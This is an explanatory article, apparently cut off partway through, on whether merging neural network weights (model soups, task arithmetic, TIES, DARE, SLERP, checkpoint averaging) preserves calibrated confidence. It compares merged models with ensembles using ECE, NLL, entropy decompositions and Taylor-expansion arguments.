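# Does merging model weights preserve or destroy calibrated uncertainty?

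## What do merging and calibrated uncertainty mean?

Model merging combines the weights of several trained neural networks into one network, without ordinary retraining. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a network turns an input into an output. The networks being merged, called parent models, share one architecture, so each weight in one parent has a counterpart in the others, and matching weights can be combined. Usually the parents are also fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model, a large general-purpose network. Fine-tuning means training a copy a little further on narrower data.

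An ensemble is an older way to use several networks together. It runs all of them on the same input and averages their outputs. An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation to run as one network, while a merge of ten takes the same amount as one. But the members of an ensemble sometimes give different answers, and a user can treat that disagreement as a warning, which a single network can't provide. Since merging leaves only one network and one answer, it is unclear whether the merged network's confidence still matches how often it is right, and whether anything remains of the disagreement between its parents.

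### Merging methods

The simplest merge is a plain average. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, on the image classification dataset ImageNet, varying the training settings from copy to copy. Writing θ for a network's full list of weights, their "uniform soup" of k models is

θ_soup = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_k) / k.

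The uniform soup reached 79.97% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below the best single copy at 80.38%. A "greedy soup" reached 81.03%. It starts with the best copy and goes down the ranking, adding each copy only if accuracy on held-out examples does not fall. On five test sets of unusual or altered images, the uniform soup scored 51.45%, compared with 47.83% for the best single copy.

The parents of a soup have usually learned the same task. For combining different tasks, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked with what fine-tuning had changed. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, and task arithmetic adds such vectors back to the pretrained model:

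θ_merged = θ_pre + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_n).

The scale λ was chosen using held-out data; with λ = 1/n, the formula gives the plain average again. Adding the vectors of two image tasks kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average, and adding all eight kept 91.2%. Vectors can also be subtracted. Fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting vector from the original model cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

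Accuracy drops as the number of tasks grows partly because the task vectors interfere with each other. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) proposes a three-step rule. It first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes (the top 20% by default) and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then elects the sign, positive or negative, whose changes have the larger total size. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign and adds the result, scaled by λ, to the pretrained weights. Suppose three trimmed vectors hold +0.5, +0.1 and −0.4 for one weight. The positive total is larger, so TIES averages the first two and gets +0.3, where a plain average would give about +0.07.

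DARE, short for "drop and rescale", prepares the parent models for a merge. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) set a random share p of each task vector to zero and multiplied the rest by 1/(1−p), which keeps the expected change the same. At p = 0.9, each surviving change becomes ten times as large. They could remove 90% and sometimes 99% of the changes with little effect on task scores. Any merging rule can then combine the thinned vectors. DARE depends on the changes being small. In the fine-tuned models they examined, most changes stayed within 0.002, but after continued pretraining the changes reached around 0.03 and DARE stopped working.

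Task scores can hold steady while the probabilities behind them move, and for confidence the probabilities matter. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) derives the expected shift in the whole output distribution when one applies DARE. To second order it is

½ · p/(1−p) · Σ F_i Δ_i²,

where Δ_i is the change in weight i and F_i measures how strongly the output distribution reacts to that weight. The factor p/(1−p) is 9 when DARE drops 90% of the changes and 99 when it drops 99%. So the average weight change survives the dropping, but the noise around it grows quickly. For R1-Distill, a model whose task vector amounts to 12% of the length of its weights, the measured damage was already 2.1 times the prediction with half the changes dropped.

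Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, moves between two parents along an arc instead of a straight line. *Querit-Reranker* (2026), which uses it to merge search-ranking models, gives the formula as

θ_merged = (sin((1−t)Ω) / sin Ω) θ_a + (sin(tΩ) / sin Ω) θ_b,

with Ω the angle between the two weight vectors and t running from 0 (all of parent a) to 1 (all of parent b). The rule takes only two models at a time. For more, one applies it repeatedly, as *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes. Implementations differ in what they feed into the formula. *SimMerge* (2026) goes layer by layer and first scales each layer's weights to length one, whereas *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) applies SLERP to the task vectors.

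SLERP's result depends on whether it is applied to full weight vectors or task vectors. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights so little that two parents' full weight vectors are almost parallel, and at such small angles SLERP is nearly the same as plain averaging. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are close to perpendicular. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, SLERP multiplies each by about 0.71, while averaging multiplies each by 0.5, so SLERP's merged model ends up about 41% further from the pretrained one. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), the paper on a widely used merging toolkit, takes SLERP's success as a sign that an arc often passes through better networks than a straight line does.

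### Why the parents usually share a start

The midpoint between two good networks may not be a good network. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by measuring the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between two trained networks. They defined the error barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error of its two ends. If the barrier is about zero (they allowed up to 2%), the two networks are linearly mode connected, meaning that the error stays low along the whole line.

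They trained two copies of a network from the same random starting weights, giving each copy the training data in a different order. For every image classifier except the smallest, error rose to the level of random guessing along the straight line between the two copies' weights. This barrier disappeared when the copies shared the first 3% of training for a small network on CIFAR-10 (a dataset of tiny images in ten classes), and the first 20% for a larger one on ImageNet.

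Part of the explanation is that a network's internal units can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained separately may therefore keep the same feature in different places, and averaging them then mixes unrelated weights. Copies of one pretrained model already share a layout, and Yadav and colleagues attribute the fact that such models can often be merged without realignment to this shared training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, a 2020 study of fine-tuned image models, found that models trained from the same pretrained weights lie in one basin, a connected region of low error, and that models trained from random weights do not.

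According to *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), language models that share a pretrained start may still end up in a few different basins, and models in different basins can generalise differently to unfamiliar data. A shared start is therefore a good reason to try a merge, but it doesn't guarantee that the merge will work. The results from Frankle and colleagues are also limited as evidence about uncertainty, because they measured error, which depends only on a network's top answer. Error can stay flat along the path between two networks while the probability attached to the top answer rises or falls.

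### Calibration, and how to measure it

A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The highest probability is the model's confidence in its answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

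Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be right.

With finite data one can only approximate this. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

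Say a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. All 100 answers fall into one bin, the gap is |0.70 − 0.90|, and the ECE is 0.20. If the model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 of those are right, the second bin has no gap and the overall ECE falls to 0.10. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. An underconfident model that gives 100 answers at 50% confidence and gets 70 right would have the same ECE of 0.20 as the overconfident model in the first example.

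ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end, a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at confidence 0.81, all correct, and 50 at 0.99, of which 40 are correct. In a single bin from 0.8 to 1.0, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is zero. If the bin is split at 0.9, the ECE is 0.19. Small differences in ECE between a merged model and its parents therefore deserve some suspicion, especially when the results come from papers that use different bins.

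Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct a model whose confidence is consistently too high or too low. It divides all logits by a single number T, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes as fitted to make held-out labels as likely as possible. With two possible answers and logits of 2 and 0, confidence is 0.88; with T = 2 it drops to 0.73. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy does too. Fitting T requires labelled examples, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the benefit fades when the inputs no longer resemble those examples.

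### Why a low calibration error is not enough

A model's confidence scores can have an ECE of zero and still be of little use. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 70 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. The second gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and the other 50 a confidence of 0.5, of which 25 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's scores help a user find the mistakes. If the user accepts the answers at 0.9 and checks the rest, 10% of the accepted answers will be wrong. The first model's scores are all the same, so the user can't use them to select answers with an error rate below 30%.

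Negative log-likelihood (NLL) detects the difference. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a confident mistake raises it sharply. The constant model in the example scores 0.61 and the informative one 0.51. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones, so a model cannot improve its expected score by predicting the base rate when it has better information.

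*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) compares neural networks for graph-structured data with a trivial baseline whose prediction never changes. On a molecule dataset with about 3.5% positive cases, the baseline had a much better ECE than the trained network, 0.006 against 0.057. Their accuracies were nearly the same, at 96.8% and 97.0%. But the trained network had the better NLL, 0.115 against 0.141.

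NLL also has a drawback, because it mixes accuracy and confidence. A merged model may have a lower NLL than its parents just because it gets more answers right. NLL can also get worse while accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues found that a network's test error on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, fell from 29% to 27% during a part of training when its NLL got worse. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, which makes it overconfident on new examples.

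Researchers use other tools to isolate how well confidence ranks likely errors. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, here gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The constant model above scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the informative one scores about 0.74. A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate on answered questions changes with the share of questions answered, when the model abstains on those with the lowest confidence.

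Merging can damage a model's overall level of confidence, its ability to rank correct answers above errors by confidence, or both. If a merge makes every confidence somewhat too high but leaves the order intact, temperature scaling can repair most of the damage. A scrambled order is harder to fix, because a single temperature cannot change the order at all on two-answer questions and has only a limited, indirect effect on it when there are more answers.

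### Disagreement between models

Both of those signals come from one network's output. Disagreement needs at least two, and a standard formula shows how it relates to the rest. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is: zero bits if all the probability sits on one answer, one bit for an even split between two. For an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities,

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

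In the literature, the left side is called total uncertainty. The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the data, and the last is epistemic uncertainty, the models' lack of knowledge. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) notes that the epistemic term is large when members disagree and vanishes when they agree.

If two members both give "yes" a probability of 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, total uncertainty is one bit, the average member uncertainty is one bit, and disagreement is zero. If one member instead gives "yes" 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average probability is still 0.5 and total uncertainty is still one bit, but each member's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.92. The question may be a toss-up in the first case, but in the second at least one member is badly wrong, and more training data might resolve the disagreement.

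A single network's output of 0.5 looks the same in both cases. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets the epistemic uncertainty of a single probabilistic predictor to zero by construction, because there is no second prediction to compare it with. A merged model is also a single predictor, so even if its output matched the ensemble's average exactly, that one distribution would give only the total uncertainty and couldn't be used to recover the two parts. A developer who keeps the parent models can still run them and compare their predictions, but this requires the extra computation that merging was meant to avoid.

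Some models output a number instead of a choice, such as reward models, which score responses for human preference. Their uncertainty is measured with variance instead of entropy. An ensemble's total variance is the average of its members' variances plus the variance of their mean predictions. If each member outputs only a score, only the second term can be computed, from the spread of the scores.

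Disagreement between ensemble members is an imperfect sign of ignorance. Gillis and Trappenberg report criticism that the entropy formula understates ignorance when members give spread-out but different distributions, and they treat the split of uncertainty into data noise and ignorance as a modelling convention. Members can also agree too much. Vieira and colleagues trained graph networks whose independently initialised members converged on nearly the same predictions. On classification tasks, the ensemble raised the likelihood of the test labels by less than 1%, compared with roughly 20% in classic image experiments.

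Starting from the same weights makes models easier to average, but it probably also means they disagree less before they are merged. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights shared a loss basin and made similar mistakes, while models trained from random starts made different ones.

### The other "calibration" in merging research

In the merging literature of 2025 and 2026, "calibration" usually means correcting a merged model's internal computations rather than matching its confidence to its accuracy. *FeatCal* (2026) adjusts a merged model's weights so that its internal features, the intermediate values its layers compute, are closer to those of the task-specific parents. In *Error-Subspace Calibration for Multi-Task Model Merging*, Cho, Cho and Yun (2026) pursue the same aim with ESCal, which adds small modules and raises the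 average accuracy of an eight-task merge from 69.06% to 87.54%. HARC, the method in *When Model Merging Breaks Routing*, corrects the router, the component of a mixture-of-experts model that sends each piece of input to one of several specialised subnetworks.

These papers mainly report task scores, which don't measure whether confidence matches accuracy. Aligning features could still affect calibration indirectly, since *FeatCal* traces how a shift in features changes the logits and therefore the probabilities. But a merged model that copied its parents perfectly would also copy their overconfidence. In these papers, a "calibration set" is a small batch of inputs for aligning features, not labelled examples for fitting a temperature. Some merging papers do use "calibration" in the older sense. *DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) calls a model well calibrated when its predicted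 probabilities match how often it is correct.

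## Why does averaging weights not calibrate a model as an ensemble does?

Ensembles of neural networks are often better calibrated than their members. A model soup can match an ensemble in accuracy. When Wortsman and colleagues combined three CLIP models that they had fine-tuned with different amounts of random alteration to the training images, the soup scored 80.24% on ImageNet and the ensemble scored 80.19%. The soup would also match the ensemble's calibration under a certain mathematical condition, but real networks meet that condition only approximately, and the difference can affect confidence more than accuracy.

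### From average weights to average outputs

Let θ̄ be the plain average of k parents' weights, and let δ_i = θ_i − θ̄ be the step from that average to parent i. Fix one input and one possible answer, and write f(θ) for the logit that a network with weights θ gives that answer. A Taylor expansion describes each parent's logit in terms of the network at the average:

f(θ_i) = f(θ̄) + ∇f · δ_i + ½ δ_iᵀ H δ_i + …

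Here ∇f is the gradient at θ̄, which gives the rate at which the logit changes with each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature, or how those rates change.

Now average this over the k parents. The first term is the same for all of them. The steps δ_i add up to zero, because θ̄ is the average of the parents, so the gradient terms cancel. What remains is

average of f(θ_i) − f(θ̄) = (1/2k) Σ δ_iᵀ H δ_i + …

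The left side is the logit of an ensemble that averages its members' logits, minus the logit of the soup. If logits changed linearly with the weights between the parents, the right side would be zero. The soup and ensemble would then produce the same logits on every input, and therefore the same probabilities and ECE. Any calibration gap between a soup and a logit-averaging ensemble of the same parents therefore indicates curvature. Curvature doesn't always produce a gap, though, because two models with different logits can have the same ECE.

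The leading term of the gap grows with the square of the distance between the parents, so doubling that distance at the same curvature makes the term four times as large.

For two parents, Wortsman and colleagues derive an exact version that drops no terms. With a share α of the second parent in the soup, and δ = θ₁ − θ₀,

f_ens − f_soup = ∫₀¹ w(τ) · δᵀ H(θ_τ) δ dτ, where w(τ) = min{(1−α)τ, α(1−τ)}.

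The integral runs along the straight line from one parent to the other. The weighting w is zero at both parents and largest at the soup, so curvature near the soup gets the most weight. The total area under w is α(1−α)/2, or 1/8 for an equal mix.

A network with a single weight θ shows the effect on confidence. Suppose it chooses between two answers, and the second always has logit 0. The parents, at θ = 0 and θ = 2, give the first answer logits of 0 and 4, so the ensemble's average logit is 2. If the first answer's logit is linear, 2θ, the soup at θ = 1 also has logit 2, and its confidence is 0.88. If the logit is θ² instead, the parents' outputs don't change, but the soup's logit is 1 and its confidence is 0.73. With 4θ − θ², the parents' outputs are again the same, but the soup's logit is 3 and its confidence is 0.95. The parents' outputs therefore don't determine the soup's confidence,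 and curvature can raise or lower it. All three soups choose the first answer, so measuring accuracy would not distinguish them.

### Averaging logits and averaging probabilities

Papers use "ensemble" for two procedures, averaging the members' logits and averaging their probabilities. Wortsman and colleagues average logits, as do Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss in *Asymmetric Duos* (2025). Vieira and colleagues average probabilities, and the formula that splits an ensemble's uncertainty into data noise and disagreement also assumes averaged probabilities.

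Averaging logits and averaging probabilities can give different confidence. Suppose two members give one answer logits of 4 and 0, and both give the other answer a logit of 0. Averaging the logits gives 2, which softmax turns into a confidence of 0.88. The members' own probabilities are 0.98 and 0.50, which average to 0.74. A single very confident member has less influence on the average of probabilities because a probability can't exceed one, while a logit has no upper limit. With two members and two answers, averaging logits always gives confidence at least as high as averaging probabilities. With more members, it can give lower confidence. For example, logits of 10, 10 and −20 average to zero, for a confidence of 0.5, while the probabilities average to 0.67.

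A soup can therefore differ from a probability-averaging ensemble in two ways. For a question with two answers, expanding the probability instead of the logit gives

average probability − soup's probability ≈ p(1−p) · C + ½ p(1−p)(1−2p) · V.

In this formula, p is the probability that the soup gives its preferred answer, C is the curvature gap in the logits described earlier, and V is the variance of the members' logits. The second part is negative whenever p is above 0.5, and it becomes more negative as the members' logits spread out. This is how an ensemble lowers its confidence when its members disagree. For the example with logits 4 and 0 and no curvature, the formula gives a drop in confidence from 0.88 to 0.72, close to the exact value of 0.74.

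This reduction does not depend on curvature in the network. Even if every logit were linear in the weights, the soup would stay at 0.88, because V depends on the members' separate outputs and the soup has only one output. Methods that sample several networks from a distribution over weights can recover the reduction, but only by running each sampled network. A reward model outputs a score without a softmax, so only the curvature gap affects the score itself when reward models are averaged.

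### When lower confidence helps

Reducing confidence improves calibration only if the members were overconfident. Wu and Gales (2021) prove in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that when an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its average confidence can't exceed the members' average confidence. The ensemble's confidence is the average probability that the members assign to the ensemble's answer, and no member assigns that answer more probability than it assigns to its own top answer.

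Suppose an ensemble's members are right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.80. If the ensemble is right 84% of the time, its average confidence is still at most 0.80, so it is underconfident by at least four percentage points. Calibrated members therefore produce a miscalibrated ensemble when combining them improves accuracy, which is the usual reason for combining them.

Wu and Gales tested ensembles of three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-100. After they calibrated the members by temperature scaling, the ensembles were less confident than their accuracy justified. Fitting a temperature to the combined prediction cut the expected calibration error from 11.55% to 2.19% for an ensemble of LeNets, a small, old type of network, and from 3.22% to 1.82% for an ensemble of Wide ResNets. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) likewise treats an ensemble's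 calibration as something to fit jointly, since calibrating each member well doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated ensemble.

The same effect appears outside image benchmarks. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which uses ensembles to study uncertainty in predicting El Niño, reports underconfident ensembles, contrary to the common view that ensembling improves ECE. Its explanation is that averaging raises accuracy while holding confidence down, which worsens ECE unless the members were overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers usually are overconfident, and this is a large part of why ensembles have a good reputation for calibration.

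Unlike an ensemble's confidence, a soup's confidence can exceed the average confidence of its parents, because it comes from a new set of weights. That could be an advantage if the parents are calibrated and the soup is more accurate than they are. But overconfident parents are more common, and a soup has no built-in correction for their overconfidence.

### Comparing the losses of soup and ensemble

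The curvature result concerns logits. Wortsman and colleagues go a step further and ask whether the soup or the logit-averaging ensemble has the lower loss, measured by the NLL. For two parents, their approximation is

L_soup − L_ens ≈ α(1−α)/2 · [ −d²L_soup/dα² + β² · E_x Var_Y(Δf_Y(x)) ].

A positive result means the ensemble is better. β multiplies all logits, so it is an inverse temperature. Δf_Y(x) is the difference between the two parents' logits for answer Y on input x. The variance is over answers drawn from the soup's probabilities, and E_x averages it over inputs.

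The first term depends on how the soup's loss changes along the line between its two parents. If the loss curves upward along this line, its second derivative is positive, and the minus sign makes the term favour the soup. The second term is a variance, which can't be negative, so it can only favour the ensemble.

The linear case shows why we need both terms. NLL is a curved function of the logits, so the loss can be bowl-shaped even when the network's logits are linear in the weights. This curvature gives the soup no advantage, since the soup and the ensemble are identical in that case. The variance term removes the curvature due to NLL, so only the curvature of the network itself contributes to the difference. In the example with parent logits of 4 and 0, a linear network with β = 1 has a second derivative of 1.68 and a variance of 1.68, which cancel.

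When there are two possible answers, the variance equals p(1−p) times the squared difference between the parents' logit margins (the logit of one answer minus that of the other). If the margins differ by 4, the variance is 4 when the soup's confidence is 0.5, 1.68 at 0.88, and 0.16 at 0.99. It shrinks because a confident soup puts nearly all its probability on one answer. The variance term is also small if the parents have nearly the same logits. Confidence shrinks the term whether or not the soup is right, so a small variance term is not evidence of good calibration.

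Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on 21 pairs of CLIP models that differed in learning rate, alterations to the training images and random seed. In some pairs, one model was the starting point of fine-tuning. They mixed each pair in shares from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and evaluated the results on ImageNet and five sets of unusual images. When they excluded the highest learning rate, the approximation correlated strongly with the true difference in loss and usually had the right sign. The derivation assumes that logits are not too far from linear, which is less plausible at the highest learning rate because those models end up far from their starting weights.

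The test of the formula used the β that minimised each soup's loss, because this predicted differences in error much better than leaving β at 1. Choosing β this way amounts to temperature scaling, so the test largely removes any overall overconfidence before comparing the losses. The formula therefore helps to explain why soups and ensembles are often similar in accuracy, but it doesn't predict the ECE of a soup whose temperature hasn't been adjusted.

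### The calibration test on CLIP models

Wortsman and colleagues also measured calibration directly. They fine-tuned 20 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32, a mid-sized version of CLIP, with identical settings and different random seeds. They kept the settings fixed because varying them could itself have changed calibration, making it harder to attribute a difference to averaging. They then compared the uniform soup with the ensemble, using an ECE whose bins each hold the same number of predictions.

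Both methods improved accuracy, but only the ensemble improved calibration. The ensembles average logits, so if logits had been linear in the weights between these 20 models, the soup would have had the same calibration as the ensemble. The gap therefore shows that the logits' curvature affects calibration even among models that differ only in their seed. A plausible explanation is that the soup's logit margin was larger than the average of its parents' margins on many inputs, as in the example where the soup's confidence was 0.95 and the ensemble's was 0.88. ECE can't confirm this because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

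They also tested a soup and an ensemble whose members they had first calibrated by temperature scaling. This had no effect on the accuracy of either combination, and they conclude from the whole comparison that soups improve accuracy without improving calibration. The limit proved by Wu and Gales applies to averaged probabilities, so it doesn't determine how these variants should behave. With averaged logits, confidence can rise above the members' average. In the example with logits 4 and 0, the members' average confidence is 0.74, while averaging the logits gives 0.88. A temperature fitted to a member corrects that member's confidence, but the soup is a different network with different logits and may need a different temperature.

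This is one experiment on one model and one dataset, which the paper briefly presents as a limitation of soups. It supports the claim that a soup doesn't automatically gain an ensemble's calibration, but gives no reason to think that soups are generally worse calibrated than the models they average.

A soup may still rank its likely errors better than a single model does. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned 32 copies of ConvNeXt, an image classifier, on the object photographs of the Caltech 256 dataset and combined some of them into a greedy soup. Compared with a standard single model, the soup was more accurate and had a lower average error across the risk–coverage curve. It could also classify a larger share of the images while keeping 98% accuracy on them. The last two measures improve whenever a model gets more answers right, so some or all of the gain may come from accuracy. Because they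 used temperature scaling on their fine-tuned models throughout, the result concerns the order of the confidences more than their overall level. Adding the weighted logits of a much smaller, separately trained network improved the soup further on all three measures, so combining outputs still helped after the weights had been averaged.

### How far apart the parents can be

The expansion suggests a trade-off in how far apart the parents are. When they are close together, their soup behaves like their ensemble, but they also tend to disagree less. Greater distance may make their disagreement more useful, but the soup can then stop behaving like the ensemble.

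Wortsman and colleagues saw something like this in the accuracy of pairs of CLIP models. At low learning rates, which keep the models near their starting weights, soups and ensembles had similar accuracy, and neither did especially well. Both did well at moderate learning rates, and ensembles were more accurate than soups at high learning rates.

Their experiments on language models show that a soup can fail badly even when its models share a starting point. They fine-tuned BERT and T5, two families of pretrained language models, 32 times on each of four text classification tasks, with learning rates that differed by a factor of up to 1,000. The best single BERT-large model classified the sentiment of film reviews with 92.2% accuracy, while the uniform soup of all 32 reached 50.8%, about what guessing would achieve. The T5-large soup scored 96.0% on the same task, against 96.3% for the best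 model, but on a test of grammatical judgement its correlation with the right answers fell from 61.7 to zero. The greedy soup avoided these failures. However, it selects models only by their effect on the task score, so it can accept one that keeps the score steady but worsens calibration.

### Parents without a shared start

Vieira and colleagues tested a more extreme case by averaging the weights of graph-network ensemble members that had each started from different random weights. The soups were generally worse than a single network. On tasks with numerical answers, they predicted about as well as the constant baseline. On classification tasks, even the best soup was less accurate than the worst single network, and NLL worsened more than accuracy did.

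On one dataset, the soup had a better NLL than a single network when predicting an energy gap between electron levels in molecules, using 5% of the standard QM9 dataset. But it assigned nearly the same uncertainty to every molecule, so its uncertainty was useless for finding likely errors.

A tiny network that outputs max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) for input x shows how averaging weights can erase the differences between inputs. With weights (1, −1) or (−1, 1), it computes the absolute value of x, because swapping the two hidden units doesn't change their sum. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), which makes the output zero for every x. An ensemble of the two original networks averages their outputs instead, so it still computes the absolute value of x.

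The result was similar for the graph networks, whose members made nearly the same predictions but performed poorly when their weights were averaged. Vieira and colleagues attribute this to the many ways of reordering a network's units. Agreement between two models' outputs therefore does not indicate whether their weights can be averaged. The experiment is a reason for caution about merging models trained separately from scratch, but it provides little evidence about soups of models fine-tuned from one pretrained network.

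### Averages of checkpoints from one run

The best evidence that weight averaging can improve calibration comes from averaging within a single training run. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point during training. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes the plain average of checkpoints from the last part of a run, during which the learning rate stays fairly high so that the weights keep moving. An exponential moving average (EMA) updates a running average throughout training,

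θ_EMA ← γ θ_EMA + (1 − γ) θ,

with γ slightly below one, so that recent weights count more. Neither method changes the training run itself, and each produces one network.

*Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx, 2024) compared EMA models with ordinary models from the end of training. It found SWA and EMA about equally accurate, and measured calibration for EMA. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over three runs, with the ordinary model first.

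| Network and dataset | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 70.57 → 70.46 | 20.57 → 8.12 | 12.17 → 3.64 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.83 → 76.31 | 11.75 → 9.46 | 4.67 → 3.13 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.29 → 80.12 | 6.38 → 6.20 | 5.60 → 3.37 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.54 → 95.01 | 3.58 → 1.99 | 1.99 → 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 63.74 → 65.81 | 12.62 → 8.88 | 3.35 → 3.57 |

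The EMA model had the lower ECE in all five settings, although the difference for WideResNet was smaller than the variation between runs. For VGG-16, ECE fell by more than half with almost no change in accuracy. After temperature scaling, EMA was still better in four of the five settings, which suggests that EMA did more than lower every confidence by a similar amount.

The EMA models were also trained for less time than the ordinary models. Morales-Brotons and colleagues took each EMA model from the point of lowest validation loss, which always came before three quarters of the planned training was over, but trained the ordinary models to the end. Networks tend to become more overconfident late in training, so stopping early could have improved calibration without any averaging. EMA models stopped at the lowest loss were better calibrated than those stopped at the highest accuracy, which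 shows that the stopping point matters. A fairer test of averaging alone would compare the EMA model with the ordinary weights from the same point in training. It would also need to account for the noise in those weights, since the learning rate is still high at that point.

They attribute the gain to the diverse set of solutions that an average over time represents. The Taylor expansion makes this plausible in a limited sense. Checkpoints from one stretch of training are usually close together, so averaging their weights should behave much like averaging their logits, with little loss from curvature. The weight average would still lack the extra reduction in confidence that comes from averaging probabilities.

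Some networks also need a correction before the averaged weights work at all. Batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers, rescales a network's internal values using stored means and standard deviations, which may not suit the averaged weights. EMA models averaged over long stretches of training could fail completely, but they recovered once Morales-Brotons and colleagues recomputed the stored values from training data.

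EMA also reduced disagreement between separately trained models. Two ordinary ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-100 with different seeds gave different answers on 18.8% of the test images, compared with 11.7% for two EMA models. On Tiny-ImageNet, the share fell from 29.4% to 15.3%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for two models equals the disagreement term in the entropy formula, fell in all five settings. This is an improvement for someone who wants consistent answers after retraining, but it leaves an ensemble of averaged models with less disagreement to use as a warning. These measures don't show how well the lost disagreement had predicted errors, so it's unclear whether it was mostly noise or a useful sign of ignorance.

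### Checkpoint averaging in language models

Language model developers average checkpoints mainly to reduce noise. *MaP* (2025) describes each checkpoint as an ideal set of weights plus random noise from training. If the noise in N nearby checkpoints is independent, averaging them divides the noise variance by N. Consecutive checkpoints share most of their training history, so full independence is a strong assumption. With six checkpoints and a correlation of 0.5 between their noise, the variance would fall to 58% of its original value, compared with 17% under independence.

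Averaging reduces the noise in the weights, which should make a model's probabilities depend less on exactly when training stopped. It won't correct overconfidence that all the checkpoints share, because in this description that overconfidence is part of the ideal weights, which averaging leaves unchanged.

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) makes a comparison close to the one between soups and ensembles. It averages the weights of the most recent 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 checkpoints and, separately, combines the outputs of the same checkpoints, to see how much each method steadies language-task scores that fluctuate during training. Stable task scores can't show whether curvature affects the models' confidence too, but measuring ECE for the same models would.

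Two recent model releases illustrate current practice. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares 22 merged checkpoints on benchmarks. A plain average of all 13 checkpoints from the final stage of training ranked best overall, with an average weighted towards later checkpoints close behind. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the released base model is a weighted average of the last six pretraining checkpoints, and such averages were consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in them.

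These comparisons measure task performance, so the effect on calibration has to be inferred. The A.X K2 checkpoints are about 1.6 billion training tokens apart (a token is a word or part of a word) and cover only about 8 billion tokens in total, which keeps their weights close together. The curvature gap and the variance between their logits should therefore both be small. A merge of this kind probably leaves the model about as well or badly calibrated as its last few checkpoints.

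## What happens to confidence when models for different tasks are combined?

In soups and checkpoint averages, every parent has learned the task that the merged model will perform. When the parents have learned different tasks, usually only one of them is good at answering a given question, but the merged network also includes the weight changes of all the others, which can alter both its answers and its confidence.

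### Weaker signals and interference

Take one input from one of the tasks. Let m be the logit margin, meaning the logit of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival. If logits are roughly linear in the weights near the pretrained model, task arithmetic gives

m_merged ≈ m_pre + λs + λ(e₁ + e₂ + …).

Here m_pre is the pretrained model's margin, s is what the task's own vector adds to it, and each e is what another task's vector adds. The scale λ is usually well below one. In *AdaMerging*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that task arithmetic was most accurate on eight image tasks at λ = 0.3.

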